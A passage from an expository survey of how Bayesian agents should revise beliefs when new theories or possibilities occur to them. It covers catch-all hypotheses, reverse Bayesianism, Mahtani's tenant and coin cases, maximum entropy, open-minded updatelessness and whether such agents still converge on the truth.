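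They therefore prefer a hybrid. The agent is silent while its list of theories stays the same, which they compare to Kuhn's normal science. When a new theory arrives, the agent becomes vocal long enough to take a prior from the catch-all, compute the posteriors from all past data and rescale. Unlike the arrangement Earman rejected, the hybrid also gives the agent a rule for revolutions, at least those that add a theory about the same kinds of observation. An agent that has only considered heads and tails still can't add a theory about coins landing on their edge.

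Sterkenburg and de Heide doubt that an indefinite prior can do what the hybrid requires. If the catch-all's prior is exactly 0.2, N's posterior among the named theories must be below 0.88, because N can take at most the whole reserve. If the prior has no definite value, it is unclear whether N's posterior has any limit. Any posterior the agent wants for N then corresponds to some retroactive prior, provided N's likelihood is above zero. So they give the reserve a definite value in their own proposal.

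### Old facts as support for a new theory

Open-minded Bayesianism lets old evidence confirm a new theory. Before the data, N would have held 0.05 of the 0.85 probability given to the three named theories, or about 6 percent. After the data, its share is 65 percent. The agent calculates both figures long after learning the data, so the data can confirm N even though they are already certain. A physicist in 1915 could have taken a prior for general relativity from the catch-all and credited the theory with explaining Mercury's orbit. Hutter's solution also evaluates a new theory against all the data so far, but bases the theory's prior on the length of a program.

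The same data can support a theory or count against it, depending on which other theories are on the list. When the list contained only A and B, the data raised B's share from 0.375 to 0.55. With N also on the list, the same data lowered B's share from 0.35 to 0.19.

Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate this with a food inspector who suspects that a restaurant is ignoring hygiene rules. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes from a clean kitchen carry salmonella, and 20 percent from a dirty one. She tests five dishes, and all five test strips are positive. The likelihood of this result is 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is clean and 1 in 3,125 if it is dirty, so if she gave the two hypotheses equal priors, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is dirty. She then realizes that the strips might be contaminated, which would guarantee five positive results. If she gives all three hypotheses equal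 priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

Her evidence has also changed. She had recorded that five dishes were infected, but now she can say only that five strips were positive. An agent that may add theories later should therefore store its raw data as well as its interpretation of them.

Critics of this retroactive method say it counts the evidence twice, because the data that prompted the inspector to think of contaminated strips also confirm that hypothesis. The charge is most serious when someone builds a theory to fit the data. Sterkenburg and de Heide consider a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. After ten typical tosses, a new theory that makes that exact sequence inevitable needs a prior of only 1 in 200 to reach a posterior above 10 percent. If the agent keeps adding such theories, it may never settle on the true one, even when the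 true one is already on its list.

### The newcomer's share and the moment to add it

The rule doesn't determine how much of the catch-all's probability a new theory should take. After the data, N is the most probable of the three theories if it took 0.05, but the least probable if it took 0.005. In both cases the data multiply the odds of N against A and B together by about 29, but those odds start at 1 to 16 with the larger share and 1 to 160 with the smaller. N becomes more probable than B only if it takes more than 0.015.

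Sometimes the agent can look for facts that would settle the share. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates. The inspector, for example, could find out how often test strips are contaminated. If contamination is a thousand times rarer than dirty kitchens, it is still the more probable explanation by about 3 to 1, but if it is ten thousand times rarer, a dirty kitchen is more probable by about the same margin. Physicists had no such base rate for general relativity, so they had to judge its plausibility in other ways.

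Wenmackers and Romeijn also leave the decision to introduce a theory outside their model. They expect agents to introduce one after a surprise, when the data have a low likelihood under every named theory, and suggest that a statistical score of the current list could prompt the search. A low likelihood alone is a poor signal, since any detailed record has one. The inspector had a better reason to be suspicious, because five positives out of five is an extreme count even for a dirty kitchen.

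### How large should the reserve be?

Earman worried that new theories would deplete the reserve. If it starts at 0.2 and each new theory gets a quarter of what is left, the first gets 0.05 and the tenth gets less than 0.004, although nothing suggests that later theories are less likely to be true. The tenth can make up for this modest disadvantage by fitting the data about 13 times as well as the first, but the disadvantage grows with every addition.

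Wenmackers and Romeijn answer that an indefinite reserve can't run out, and that a humble agent may think of it as extremely close to 1. Such an agent would doubt every theory it knows but could still rank them. However, this protects new theories by giving up the limit that Sterkenburg and de Heide wanted the reserve to impose.

The size of the reserve doesn't affect how the named theories compare, but it does affect whether the agent should believe the best of them and how it should price Strevens's bet that no plausible new theory will turn up. A silent agent can't price that bet, and Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their system yields only conditional beliefs about what is probable if the true theory is already on the list.

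The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from the history of science that the true theory usually isn't among those scientists have thought of. As he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported equally well a very different one that nobody had yet conceived. His examples include the replacement of Aristotle's mechanics by Descartes's, then Newton's, then modern mechanics. He infers that today's fundamental theories probably have such unconceived alternatives too. If he is right, the catch-all needs a substantial prior, and it contains theories that fit past data about as well as the best named theory does. History would then offer some rough evidence about the catch-all's likelihood, which Salmon considered intractable.

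*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) summarizes Stanford's most detailed cases, which come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Charles Darwin thought that parents' features directly cause the similar features of their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might cause both. Francis Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on others. August Weismann never thought of a way for specialized cells to keep complete copies of an organism's hereditary information. Stanford argues that these scientists had not thought of the alternatives, rather than having weighed and rejected them.

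Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith reply that three people's oversights don't show that science as a whole has the same weakness. Other biologists fairly soon thought of what the three had missed, and the scientific community is now much larger. Stanford answers that the range of serious alternatives seems to have no clear limit, so even a long search by many people might not exhaust it. Ruhmkorff objects that the historical cases can't establish this, just as people's frequent failure to notice tigers wouldn't show that there is always a tiger nearby.

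Ruhmkorff also thinks the sample is biased, because it consists of theories that scientists later replaced. If scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them, nearly every replaced theory will have lost to a rival that nobody had thought of when scientists first accepted the older theory. This would be true even if many current theories have no serious rivals left. Stanford can't include current theories in his sample, since nobody knows whether they have unconceived rivals. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, goes further and accuses Stanford of choosing cases that suit his conclusion.

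These objections weaken the case for one large reserve that applies to every theory. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the chance of an unconceived rival differs from theory to theory. Let a be the probability, before anyone searches, that a theory has no equally well-supported rival. Let d be the probability that scientists would have found such a rival by now if there were one. Then Bayes' theorem gives

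P(no rival | none found) = 1 / (1 + (1 − d) × (1/a − 1))

Suppose a is 0.2. If scientists have hardly looked, so that d is 0.1, the probability that there is no rival rises only to 0.22. If d is 0.9, it rises to 0.71. Dellsén argues that d depends on how long scientists have accepted a theory and how their community works. An agent that accepted this argument would reserve more probability for unknown rivals to a theory that a small group proposed last year than for unknown rivals to one that has survived decades of work by many competing groups.

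Time is an imperfect guide, though. Physicists had worked with Newton's theory of gravitation for more than two centuries before Einstein found a better one. The value of d depends on how hard the missing theory is to think of, which the agent can't judge directly.

The agent also needs a value for a. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2013) addresses the related question of when a failure to find alternatives to a theory confirms it, and what scientists should believe about how many alternatives exist. Tushar Menon objects that the failure provides significant support only if scientists start with contrived beliefs about that number. Dawid replies that the required beliefs are plausible in a research field with a record of success.

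## Should old beliefs keep their proportions when a new possibility appears?

When the open-minded agent of the previous section took a new theory's prior from the catch-all, theories A and B stayed in the ratio 5 to 6. Economists and philosophers have proposed this as a general rule for awareness growth, which means coming to entertain a proposition one had not considered before. Let P be the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows and P⁺ its probabilities afterwards. For any two propositions A and B that the agent had already considered, and to which it gave some probability, the rule is

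P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) named the rule in *Reverse Bayesianism*. It is conditionalization in reverse, because the agent adds possibilities instead of removing them.

### Deriving the rule from choices

Karni and Vierø begin with the acts open to a person and the consequences those acts might have. A state is a complete list of what each act would lead to, so two acts and two consequences make four states. The person may consider some of these states impossible. Awareness can then grow in two ways, and a third kind of discovery revises which states are possible:

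- **A new consequence.** Columbus could plan for losing ships or turning back, but not for finding an unknown continent. With a third consequence, the two acts make nine states.
- **A new act.** The invention of sound recording let people do something they had never thought of doing. A third act splits each of the original four states in two, which makes eight.
- **A new link between an act and a consequence.** French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and so bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. They knew of the act and the disease but thought that one could not lead to the other.

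In the yellow fever case the relevant state had probability 0, and conditionalization could never have raised it.

Karni and Vierø assume that the person maximizes expected utility at every stage, and that discoveries do not change how the person ranks lotteries over familiar consequences. Their main axiom requires that if two acts have the same outcome in all the new states, the person ranks them as before.

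The ratio rule follows by cancellation. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £20 if it snows. Rain must then be twice as probable as snow in that person's opinion. Now it occurs to the person that there might be mist instead. Add £5 in case of mist to both bets. By the axiom the person is still indifferent, so

10 × P⁺(rain) + 5 × P⁺(mist) = 20 × P⁺(snow) + 5 × P⁺(mist)

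The mist terms cancel, so rain is still twice as probable as snow. This holds whatever the probability of mist is, so the axioms do not determine that probability. Karni and Vierø correctly reply that Bayesian theory does not determine priors either. But a standard agent chooses its prior once, before seeing the evidence, while this agent must make a similar choice every time it has a new idea, often after seeing the evidence.

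People often violate expected utility theory in experiments. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) therefore derives the rule again from weaker axioms, which require only that a person's choices reflect a single set of probabilities.

### Adding a possibility and splitting one

Mist is an addition, because it excludes all the kinds of weather the person had considered. If it gets a probability of 0.2, everything else shrinks by a fifth:

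| | Rain | Snow | Sun | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | not considered |
| After | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Philosophers call this expansion. In refinement, the person instead notices a distinction within the old possibilities, for example that the air might be humid or not:

| | Rain | Snow | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After, humid | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
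| After, not humid | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| After, total | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Here the old possibilities still cover everything, so keeping their ratios means keeping their probabilities.

The philosopher Richard Bradley endorses both patterns in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), where he uses a similar weather example. He argues that learning that one's categories were too coarse is no reason to change one's opinions about them. When a new possibility excludes the old ones, confidence in the old ones has to fall, and he thinks the conservative response is to preserve the old beliefs' relations to one another.

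### Discoveries that also rule something out

The original theorem about new consequences assumes that every state with positive probability before a discovery still has positive probability after it. But a discovery that introduces one possibility can also refute another. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, weaken the main axiom to allow this. The ratio rule then applies only to old states that are still possible. They also drop the assumption about lotteries, which other economists had shown to be redundant.

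Their example is an injured athlete considering a painkiller. He is sure that without it he can't compete until next year, and thinks that with it he has an even chance of competing next month. Then he learns that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will miss next month's competition while he recovers from the addiction, and he might never compete again. The discovery adds a state in which the drug ends his career and rules out the one in which it lets him compete next month.

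Only one of his old states survives, in which he returns next year whether or not he takes the drug. This leaves no ratio to preserve, so the rule permits any split of probability between this state and the new one. The rule fixes the ratio between old states when at least two survive. Suppose three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a discovery rules out the most probable one and adds a new state with probability 0.4. The survivors share the remaining 0.6 in the ratio 3 to 2, so they get 0.36 and 0.24.

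The timing can matter, because if the athlete adds the new state today but does not rule out the old one until next week, he might take the drug in between. The theory also does not specify which states a discovery rules out. Karni and colleagues point out that Trofim Lysenko revived the doctrine that organisms inherit acquired characteristics long after the discovery of genetics, which others thought had refuted it.

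One justification for keeping the ratios of belief among surviving hypotheses is an asymmetry in evidence, which can falsify a hypothesis but otherwise can only support one. Yet evidence that refutes neither of two hypotheses can still favour one over the other, and critics argue that a new idea can do the same.

### The tenant and the coin

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes two cases that look identical to the rule but call for different answers.

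In one case, a visitor is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. Someone is singing in the shower. The visitor gives a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob, and then realizes that there might be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. It then occurs to them that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

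If the rule covers every proposition, the visitor must give zero probability to another tenant singing, because "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" had the same probability and must stay equal. The result is the same if the rule covers only propositions that exclude each other. "The landlord is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must stay equally probable, so each keeps 0.5. "The landlord is singing" and "Bob is singing" must also stay equally probable, so Bob gets 0.5 and the other tenant gets 0.

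The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson propose a more careful restriction. They apply the rule to a pair of propositions only when the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to them, meaning that either both are incompatible with it or supposing it true would leave their ratio unchanged. "The landlord is singing" and "Bob is singing" qualify, because neither is singing if another tenant is. Pairing either with "a tenant is singing" does not qualify, because that proposition would be true if another tenant were singing. The visitor can therefore give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant, which seems right.

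The same restriction gives the wrong answer for the coin. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so they must stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads falls to 0.4 and tails rises to 0.6, as though an engraving could make a fair coin favour tails. The sensible answers differ:

| Flat | Coin | Before | Flat, after | Coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Heads | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
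| Bob | Tails with lion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | Tails with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | Any tails | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The initial probabilities and the logical relations are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these can give both answers.

Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never considered. Someone visiting a communal house for the first time would be only mildly surprised to hear another tenant, while an old friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so she infers that their dispositions already differed. If such dispositions count as probabilities, and an unfamiliar voice prompts the new idea, ordinary conditionalization can explain the change in belief.

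She does not claim that this covers radically new concepts, and it is hard to see what disposition a physicist in 1850 could have had towards general relativity. The coin case also has a simpler explanation, which is that the person knows the coin is fair and that the engraving makes no difference to the toss. They can answer from that knowledge without any hidden opinion about Stonehenge, but the list of initial probabilities does not include it.

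### When a new idea acts as evidence

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples in which the new idea is relevant to the old ones. For instance, after Einstein proposed special relativity, physicists changed their relative confidence in two claims they already understood: that everyone measures the same speed of light, and that the measured speed depends on the observer's speed.

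Suppose a man sees his partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter his best friend's house. He can think of only two explanations, an affair and a social call between friends, and gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Another friend then suggests that the two might be planning his surprise birthday party. If he gives the party a probability of 0.5, and assumes that in that case they are only friends, the probability of an affair falls to 0.4 and the probability that they are only friends rises to 0.6. He has not been irrational, even though the ratio of the two probabilities has changed from 4:1 to 2:3.

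Something does stay fixed in this example. If he supposes that one of the two original explanations is correct, the probability of an affair is still 0.8. Steele and Stefánsson call this weaker principle Awareness Rigidity:

P⁺(A | T*) = P(A)

Here T* is, roughly, the claim that the truth lies among the old possibilities.

In refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so T* is certain and the principle again requires every old probability to stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson reject this requirement too. Suppose someone thinks a cinema is equally likely to be showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to them that the film's language might be easy or difficult, and that the simple-minded owner probably chose something easy. They associate easy language with thrillers. If easy language has a probability of 0.8, and a thriller has a probability of 0.7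 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

A defender might say that this person should have reached that conclusion earlier, from what they knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the person lacked a necessary link in the reasoning, because they had never thought of language as something that could be more or less difficult. Another defence divides the change into two steps, in which awareness first grows with all the ratios intact, and the person then learns something that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps for the person to learn from. Mahtani adds that if the new possibility starts with probability 0, the second step cannot raise it by conditionalization.

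Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that awareness growth affects and those it doesn't. "Thriller" used to cover two possibilities, one for each language, and now covers four. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person could violate Awareness Rigidity when a possibility is added rather than split.

### What a restricted rule can do

The ratio rule is still plausible when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between two old ones, and Steele and Stefánsson accept it in that case. But their test for irrelevance uses the agent's new probabilities, so the agent must already have some opinion about how the new possibility relates to the old ones before it can tell whether the rule applies.

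Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, offers a more promising defence by separating two tasks. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, then extends its probabilities to the revised set. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of the first task before we can properly state a rule for the second.

This separation removes the conflict between the flat and the coin, because the ratio rule now gives the right answer in both cases. The visitor adds another tenant alongside the landlord and Bob, so those two keep their ratio. The person with the coin splits tails into two engravings, so heads and tails keep theirs. However, the agent needs some other basis for deciding what it is adding to and what it is splitting, such as knowing how coins work. The cinema is still a problem, because it is clearly a case of refinement and the probabilities change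 anyway.

An independent argument for the rule would help. Conditionalization has several, including the Dutch book argument. Pettigrew, a critic of reverse Bayesianism, examines in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* whether such arguments can also yield a rule for awareness growth.

### Was the possibility there all along?

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, denies that awareness growth ever adds possibilities from outside. In her view, the agent becomes able to tell apart possibilities that it had previously lumped together.

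In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a poetry collection. She argues that orthodox Bayesianism already gives this person a third proposition, "something else", because an orthodox agent's propositions must include the negation of each one it considers and must together cover everything that could be true. When the person learns about short stories, this catch-all splits in two, as it does in open-minded Bayesianism, so every expansion becomes a refinement.

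The usual objection is that nobody can assign a probability to a catch-all without knowing what it contains. De Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing its details. For example, a book given by someone who loves experimental literature is probably neither a novel nor a poetry collection. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many theories have failed may reasonably expect the current ones to fail too.

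Ordinary propositions can be just as obscure as a catch-all. A layperson who hears that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are the two leading candidates for a fundamental theory may understand neither, or have no idea which is more probable. If obscurity disqualified a proposition, Bayesians would have to give up much of what they study. She also argues that orthodox Bayesian logic contains no distinction between a catch-all and any other negation, such as "it will not rain".

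This is a good answer to the claim that catch-alls are uniquely defective, and it also handles Mahtani's cases. The visitor's initial beliefs should have included some probability that a third person was singing, and the coin-tosser's should have included some probability of tails with another engraving. Each person can then split the right proposition without changing the probabilities of the others.

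But these replies help mainly with the catch-all's prior and leave its likelihood unspecified. De Canson shows that similar difficulties arise elsewhere, but that doesn't tell us what the likelihood is. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that rationality requires everyone to have a catch-all, even if people can entertain one.

Someone convinced that every book must be a novel or a poetry collection is a harder case, because they have no "something else" to split. De Canson treats the mistake as a failure of logical omniscience, the unrealistic requirement that an agent recognize every necessary truth, and argues that orthodox Bayesianism already faced this problem. That is a fair reply to the charge that orthodoxy has a new problem, but it gives such a person no rule to follow. Her account also describes how the set of propositions changes but not how the probabilities should change, so it doesn't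 resolve the cinema case.

### Recomputing everything

An agent can avoid carrying its old probabilities forward at all. The maximum-entropy approach assigns new ones from scratch, making them as even as the agent's information allows. The agent chooses the distribution with the largest value of

H(P) = − sum over all possibilities of P × log P

among those that fit what it knows. With three possibilities and no other information, each gets one third. Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn (2024), in *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology*, apply this to a woman called Anne who finds her lawn wet in the morning.

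Anne initially gives rain a probability of 0.15. She expects a wet lawn with probability 0.99 if it rained and 0.05 if it did not, so seeing the wet lawn raises her probability for rain to 0.78. Then she hears that her neighbour has bought a sprinkler. She thinks the probability that it came on overnight is 0.01, and that the probability of a wet lawn if it did is 0.8. She sets aside her observation of the lawn, finds the most even probability distribution that fits all her initial and new assumptions, and conditionalizes on the wet lawn again.

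The probability of rain is still 0.78, because her original figures already determined it. The calculation counts the sprinkler among the causes that made the lawn wet 5 percent of the time without rain. If the neighbour then tells her that the sprinkler came on, the probability of rain falls to 0.19. An agent that had known about sprinklers from the beginning would reach the same figures.

Unlike reverse Bayesianism, this approach gives every possibility a definite probability. But those probabilities depend largely on the information the agent supplies. If the coin-tosser specifies only that there are three outcomes, heads gets a probability of 1/3. If they add that the coin is fair, heads gets 1/2 and each engraving gets 1/4.

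### What people do

*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory tests of the ratio rule, also known as reverse Bayesianism. An earlier version of the study describes two pre-registered experiments in which something unforeseen happened. Participants did not systematically depart from the rule when the new world contained elements of the old one. They also did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one. When a change of regime was possible, however, they eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one, and the ratio rule no longer described their behavior well.

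Fuchs and colleagues tested people on stories like Anne's, with 237 participants in one experiment and 288 in another. The stories concerned a wet lawn, low magnesium levels, agitated dogs and a car that was slow to start. Each had two possible causes, and the experimenters described the probabilities in words such as "very unlikely". Some participants knew about both causes from the start, while others learned of the second only after judging the first. In the first experiment, the order made no significant difference to their estimates (p = 0.25), as the maximum-entropy approach predicts, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The test statistics printed for the second experiment add little, because they are almost the same as those for the first and even give the number of participants as 237 instead of 288.

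One group in each experiment also judged the probability of the first cause after hearing that the second existed, but before learning whether it had occurred. Their estimates fell, though the drop was significant only in the second experiment (p = 0.003, against p = 0.16 in the first). The drop is hard to explain with the maximum-entropy approach, which predicts almost no change, or with the ratio rule, since adding the sprinkler only splits the old possibilities. It fits Steele and Stefánsson's claim that a new idea can act as evidence. But the participants also learned how often the second cause occurred and what it did, so they gained information as well as awareness.

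### Can a fixed set of propositions express a new concept?

All these proposals assume that the agent already understands the new proposition. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues that Bayesian updating cannot explain how the agent came to understand it. Conditionalization only changes the probabilities on a fixed algebra, the set of propositions that the agent can combine with "and", "or" and "not". It does not give those propositions their meaning. Someone who looks at a cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is blue rather than green, but they must already have the idea of blue.

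De Canson's defence is limited because conditionalization cannot add a new proposition to an algebra. Orthodox Bayesianism can represent the book-receiver before and after hearing of short stories, but the algebra afterwards contains a proposition that the earlier one lacks.

Wu draws on David Hume's view that people get the idea of a necessary connection between cause and effect from a feeling, which arises when many similar cases have led the mind to move from one event to its usual companion. A learner could track every correlation correctly and still lack that idea. But some models do more than adjust probabilities. Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum built one that starts with a meaningless symbol and learns laws that give the symbol the role of an intervention, an action that changes a system from outside. Wu accepts that this model really learns a concept's role, though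 it does not explain the feeling Hume described.

Whether a fixed language can express a new concept depends on what counts as having a concept. On a generous standard, an agent has every concept it could build from its basic vocabulary, so a fixed language never yields a new one. Solomonoff's agent, for example, has every computable theory from the start. On a stricter standard, an agent has only the concepts it can actually use, and it gains a new one when it first constructs a useful combination. A physicist who knew all the mathematics behind general relativity in 1914 would still have lacked the theory by this standard.

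### Keeping plans made in ignorance

A new idea can also undermine a plan. Some decision theorists recommend being updateless, which means following the plan that looked best at the start rather than choosing again after each observation. *Open-minded updatelessness* examines what such an agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that would have changed the plan. The work is motivated by a worry that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments before they have thought of everything relevant.

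The example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her perfectly. Suppose she gains 3 if she dares and the opponent swerves, gets 0 if she swerves, and loses 10 in a crash. Her best plan is to dare whatever the opponent does, because the opponent will foresee this and swerve.

Then the opponent dares, and it occurs to Alice that some opponents might be crazy and dare whatever she does. A closed-minded agent ignores this possibility, keeps to its plan and crashes. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have given to crazy opponents if it had thought of them at the start, and follows the plan that would have been best under that prior. If that prior is 0.5, always daring has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5, so Alice should swerve when the opponent dares.

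A sane opponent can exploit this. It foresees that Alice will think of crazy opponents and swerve, so it dares, and she gets 0 instead of the 3 she would have gained by being stubborn. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that no policy can always be both optimal by the agent's revised prior and immune to this kind of exploitation. It favours optimality, arguing that an agent who endorses its revised prior should accept some exploitation.

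With these payoffs, Alice should swerve if the prior for a crazy opponent is above 3/13, or about 0.23, and dare if it is below. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine which she should do, because it does not constrain the probability of a possibility she has just thought of.

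## Will an agent that keeps adding theories still reach the truth?

A standard Bayesian agent can't add to its list of theories, but if the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, then with probability 1 the agent's forecasts come to match that theory's forecasts. Statisticians call this merger. An open-minded agent, which takes priors for new theories from a catch-all hypothesis, can lose this guarantee even when the true theory is already on its list.

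### Weak and strong merger

Weak merger concerns the next observation. If the coin is fair, an agent that weakly merges with the truth gives the next toss a probability of heads that converges to 0.5. If the agent has a fixed list of theories, its probabilities for the next ten tosses, or any other fixed number, also converge to the true ones. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied weak merger to find out when the players of an infinitely long game settle into an equilibrium.

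Strong merger covers all future events at once, including those that no finite run of data could settle, such as whether the share of heads will approach exactly one half. The adaptive challenger, which learns a coin's bias from the tosses, weakly merges with the truth when the coin is fair, because its forecasts approach 0.5. But it never strongly merges, because its forecasts are those of an agent that spreads its prior evenly over all possible biases, and such an agent gives probability 0 to the bias being exactly one half.

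An agent strongly merges with the truth if the truth is on its fixed list of hypotheses. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that one forecaster strongly merges with another if it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the other. An agent that gives the true hypothesis a prior of 0.1 meets this condition, because it gives every event at least a tenth of the event's true probability. Kalai and Lehrer call that tenth a "grain of truth".

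"With probability 1" allows for exceptions. A fair coin could land heads forever, and an agent that had also considered a two-headed coin would then converge on the wrong theory. Together, such exceptions have probability 0, but which sequences are exceptions depends on the agent's other theories and its priors. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, study this question for computable forecasters and show that weak merger can define two standard classes of random sequence.

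### How newcomers displace the true theory

If the agent stops adding theories at some point, it becomes a standard agent with a longer list, and the guarantee applies again. Sterkenburg and de Heide ask what happens if the agent never stops. They see no reason to assume that whoever proposes theories will know when the true one is on the list.

Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent's only named theory is that the coin is fair. This theory has a prior of 0.5, and the catch-all has the other 0.5. After every ten tosses, somebody proposes a new theory on which the tosses so far were bound to come out exactly as they did, the next toss will land heads with probability 0.9, and the coin is fair from then on. The agent gives the first of these theories a prior of 0.25, the next 0.125, and so on, so the catch-all always has some prior left. It scores each new theory on all the data so far, as Wenmackers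 and Romeijn's rule requires.

| Tosses so far | Prior of the newest theory | Its posterior | Posterior of the fair coin | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 99.8% | about 1 in 500 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.125 | over 99.6% | about 1 in 260,000 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.0625 | over 99.6% | about 1 in 130 million | 0.90 |

Each new theory has half the prior of the one before it, but a likelihood of 1. Ten more tosses have cut the likelihoods of all the older theories by a factor of several hundred or more. The agent therefore gives heads a probability of about 0.90 on one toss in every ten, forever, however the coin lands. Earman had worried that late theories would get too little probability to compete, but Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that the danger here is that they get too much.

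The silent agent, which chooses the posteriors of new theories directly, can fail even without such fitting. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and the agent keeps giving a posterior of 0.2 to new theories that guarantee tails on the next toss, its forecast for tails will keep returning to at least 0.2.

The failure is surprising because the agent always seems to hold a large grain of truth. Each time it reassigns its priors, the fair coin gets at least half of the probability given to the named theories. But the agent didn't make its earlier forecasts from those reassigned priors. After thirty tosses, it has a theory on which the first ten were certain, though at the time it gave each of them a probability of only 0.5. An agent that had held the final list from the start would merge with the truth with probability 1. This doesn't guarantee success here, because somebody chose the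 list by looking at the tosses, so the actual sequence can be one of the probability-zero exceptions.

### The forward-looking repair

To work out what a guarantee for such an agent could look like, Sterkenburg and de Heide first assume a hypothesis and posterior scheme, a rule that takes every possible finite run of observations and returns the theories the agent would then have, together with their posteriors. They need the scheme because no single set of sequences can guarantee the agent's success whatever theories arrive. For any sequence, there is a theory that makes that sequence certain, and an agent with that theory would end up following the theory. Assuming a timetable of theories that ignores the data isn't enough either, because the dangerous theories are the ones that people fit to the data.

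A scheme determines the agent's forecast after any run of observations. Multiplying these forecasts together gives a measure called the completed agent measure. If the agent gave the results of three successive tosses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, this measure gives the sequence a probability of 0.025. Unlike the reassigned priors, it records what the agent actually predicted. In the coin example, each time a newcomer's bet on heads loses, the agent has given the result a probability of about 0.1 when the true probability was 0.5. After ten lost bets, the completed measure gives the sequence less than a millionth of its true probability. With more losses, this fraction falls below any fixed positive number, so the measure does not keep a grain of truth.

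The simpler of their two repairs is a budget. The agent has a fixed total d of posterior probability to hand out to all future newcomers, and no newcomer may receive more than a cap c, which is below 1. A newcomer that enters with posterior p shrinks the shares of all the older theories by a factor of 1 − p. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, however many newcomers arrive, the product of these factors never falls below

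e^(−d / (1 − c))

With a budget of 0.5 and a cap of 0.25, this is 0.51. If the newcomers in the coin example entered with posteriors of 0.25, 0.125 and so on, the agent's mistaken forecasts would be 0.60, 0.55, 0.525 and so on, approaching 0.5.

Sterkenburg and de Heide regard the budget mainly as a technical device and prefer a version that keeps the catch-all. The catch-all has a definite prior, and new theories take their priors from it as before. But the agent now gives a new theory a likelihood on past data equal to the probability that the agent's own forecasts gave those data, regardless of what the theory implies about them. The agent thus treats the theory as having predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did, so the theory's posterior on entry equals its prior share among the named theories. Sterkenburg and de Heide borrowed this idea from research on combining the forecasts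 of several experts, some of whom abstain part of the time.

In the coin example, the newcomers now enter with shares of 1/3, 1/7 and 1/15, and the forecasts are 0.63, 0.56 and 0.53. The product of the factors 2/3, 6/7, 14/15 and so on never falls below 0.5, which is 1 minus the initial reserve. The agent's total loss therefore never exceeds the fair coin's by more than one bit, however many theories it adds. Under the original rule, it loses an average of about 0.7 bits with every newcomer.

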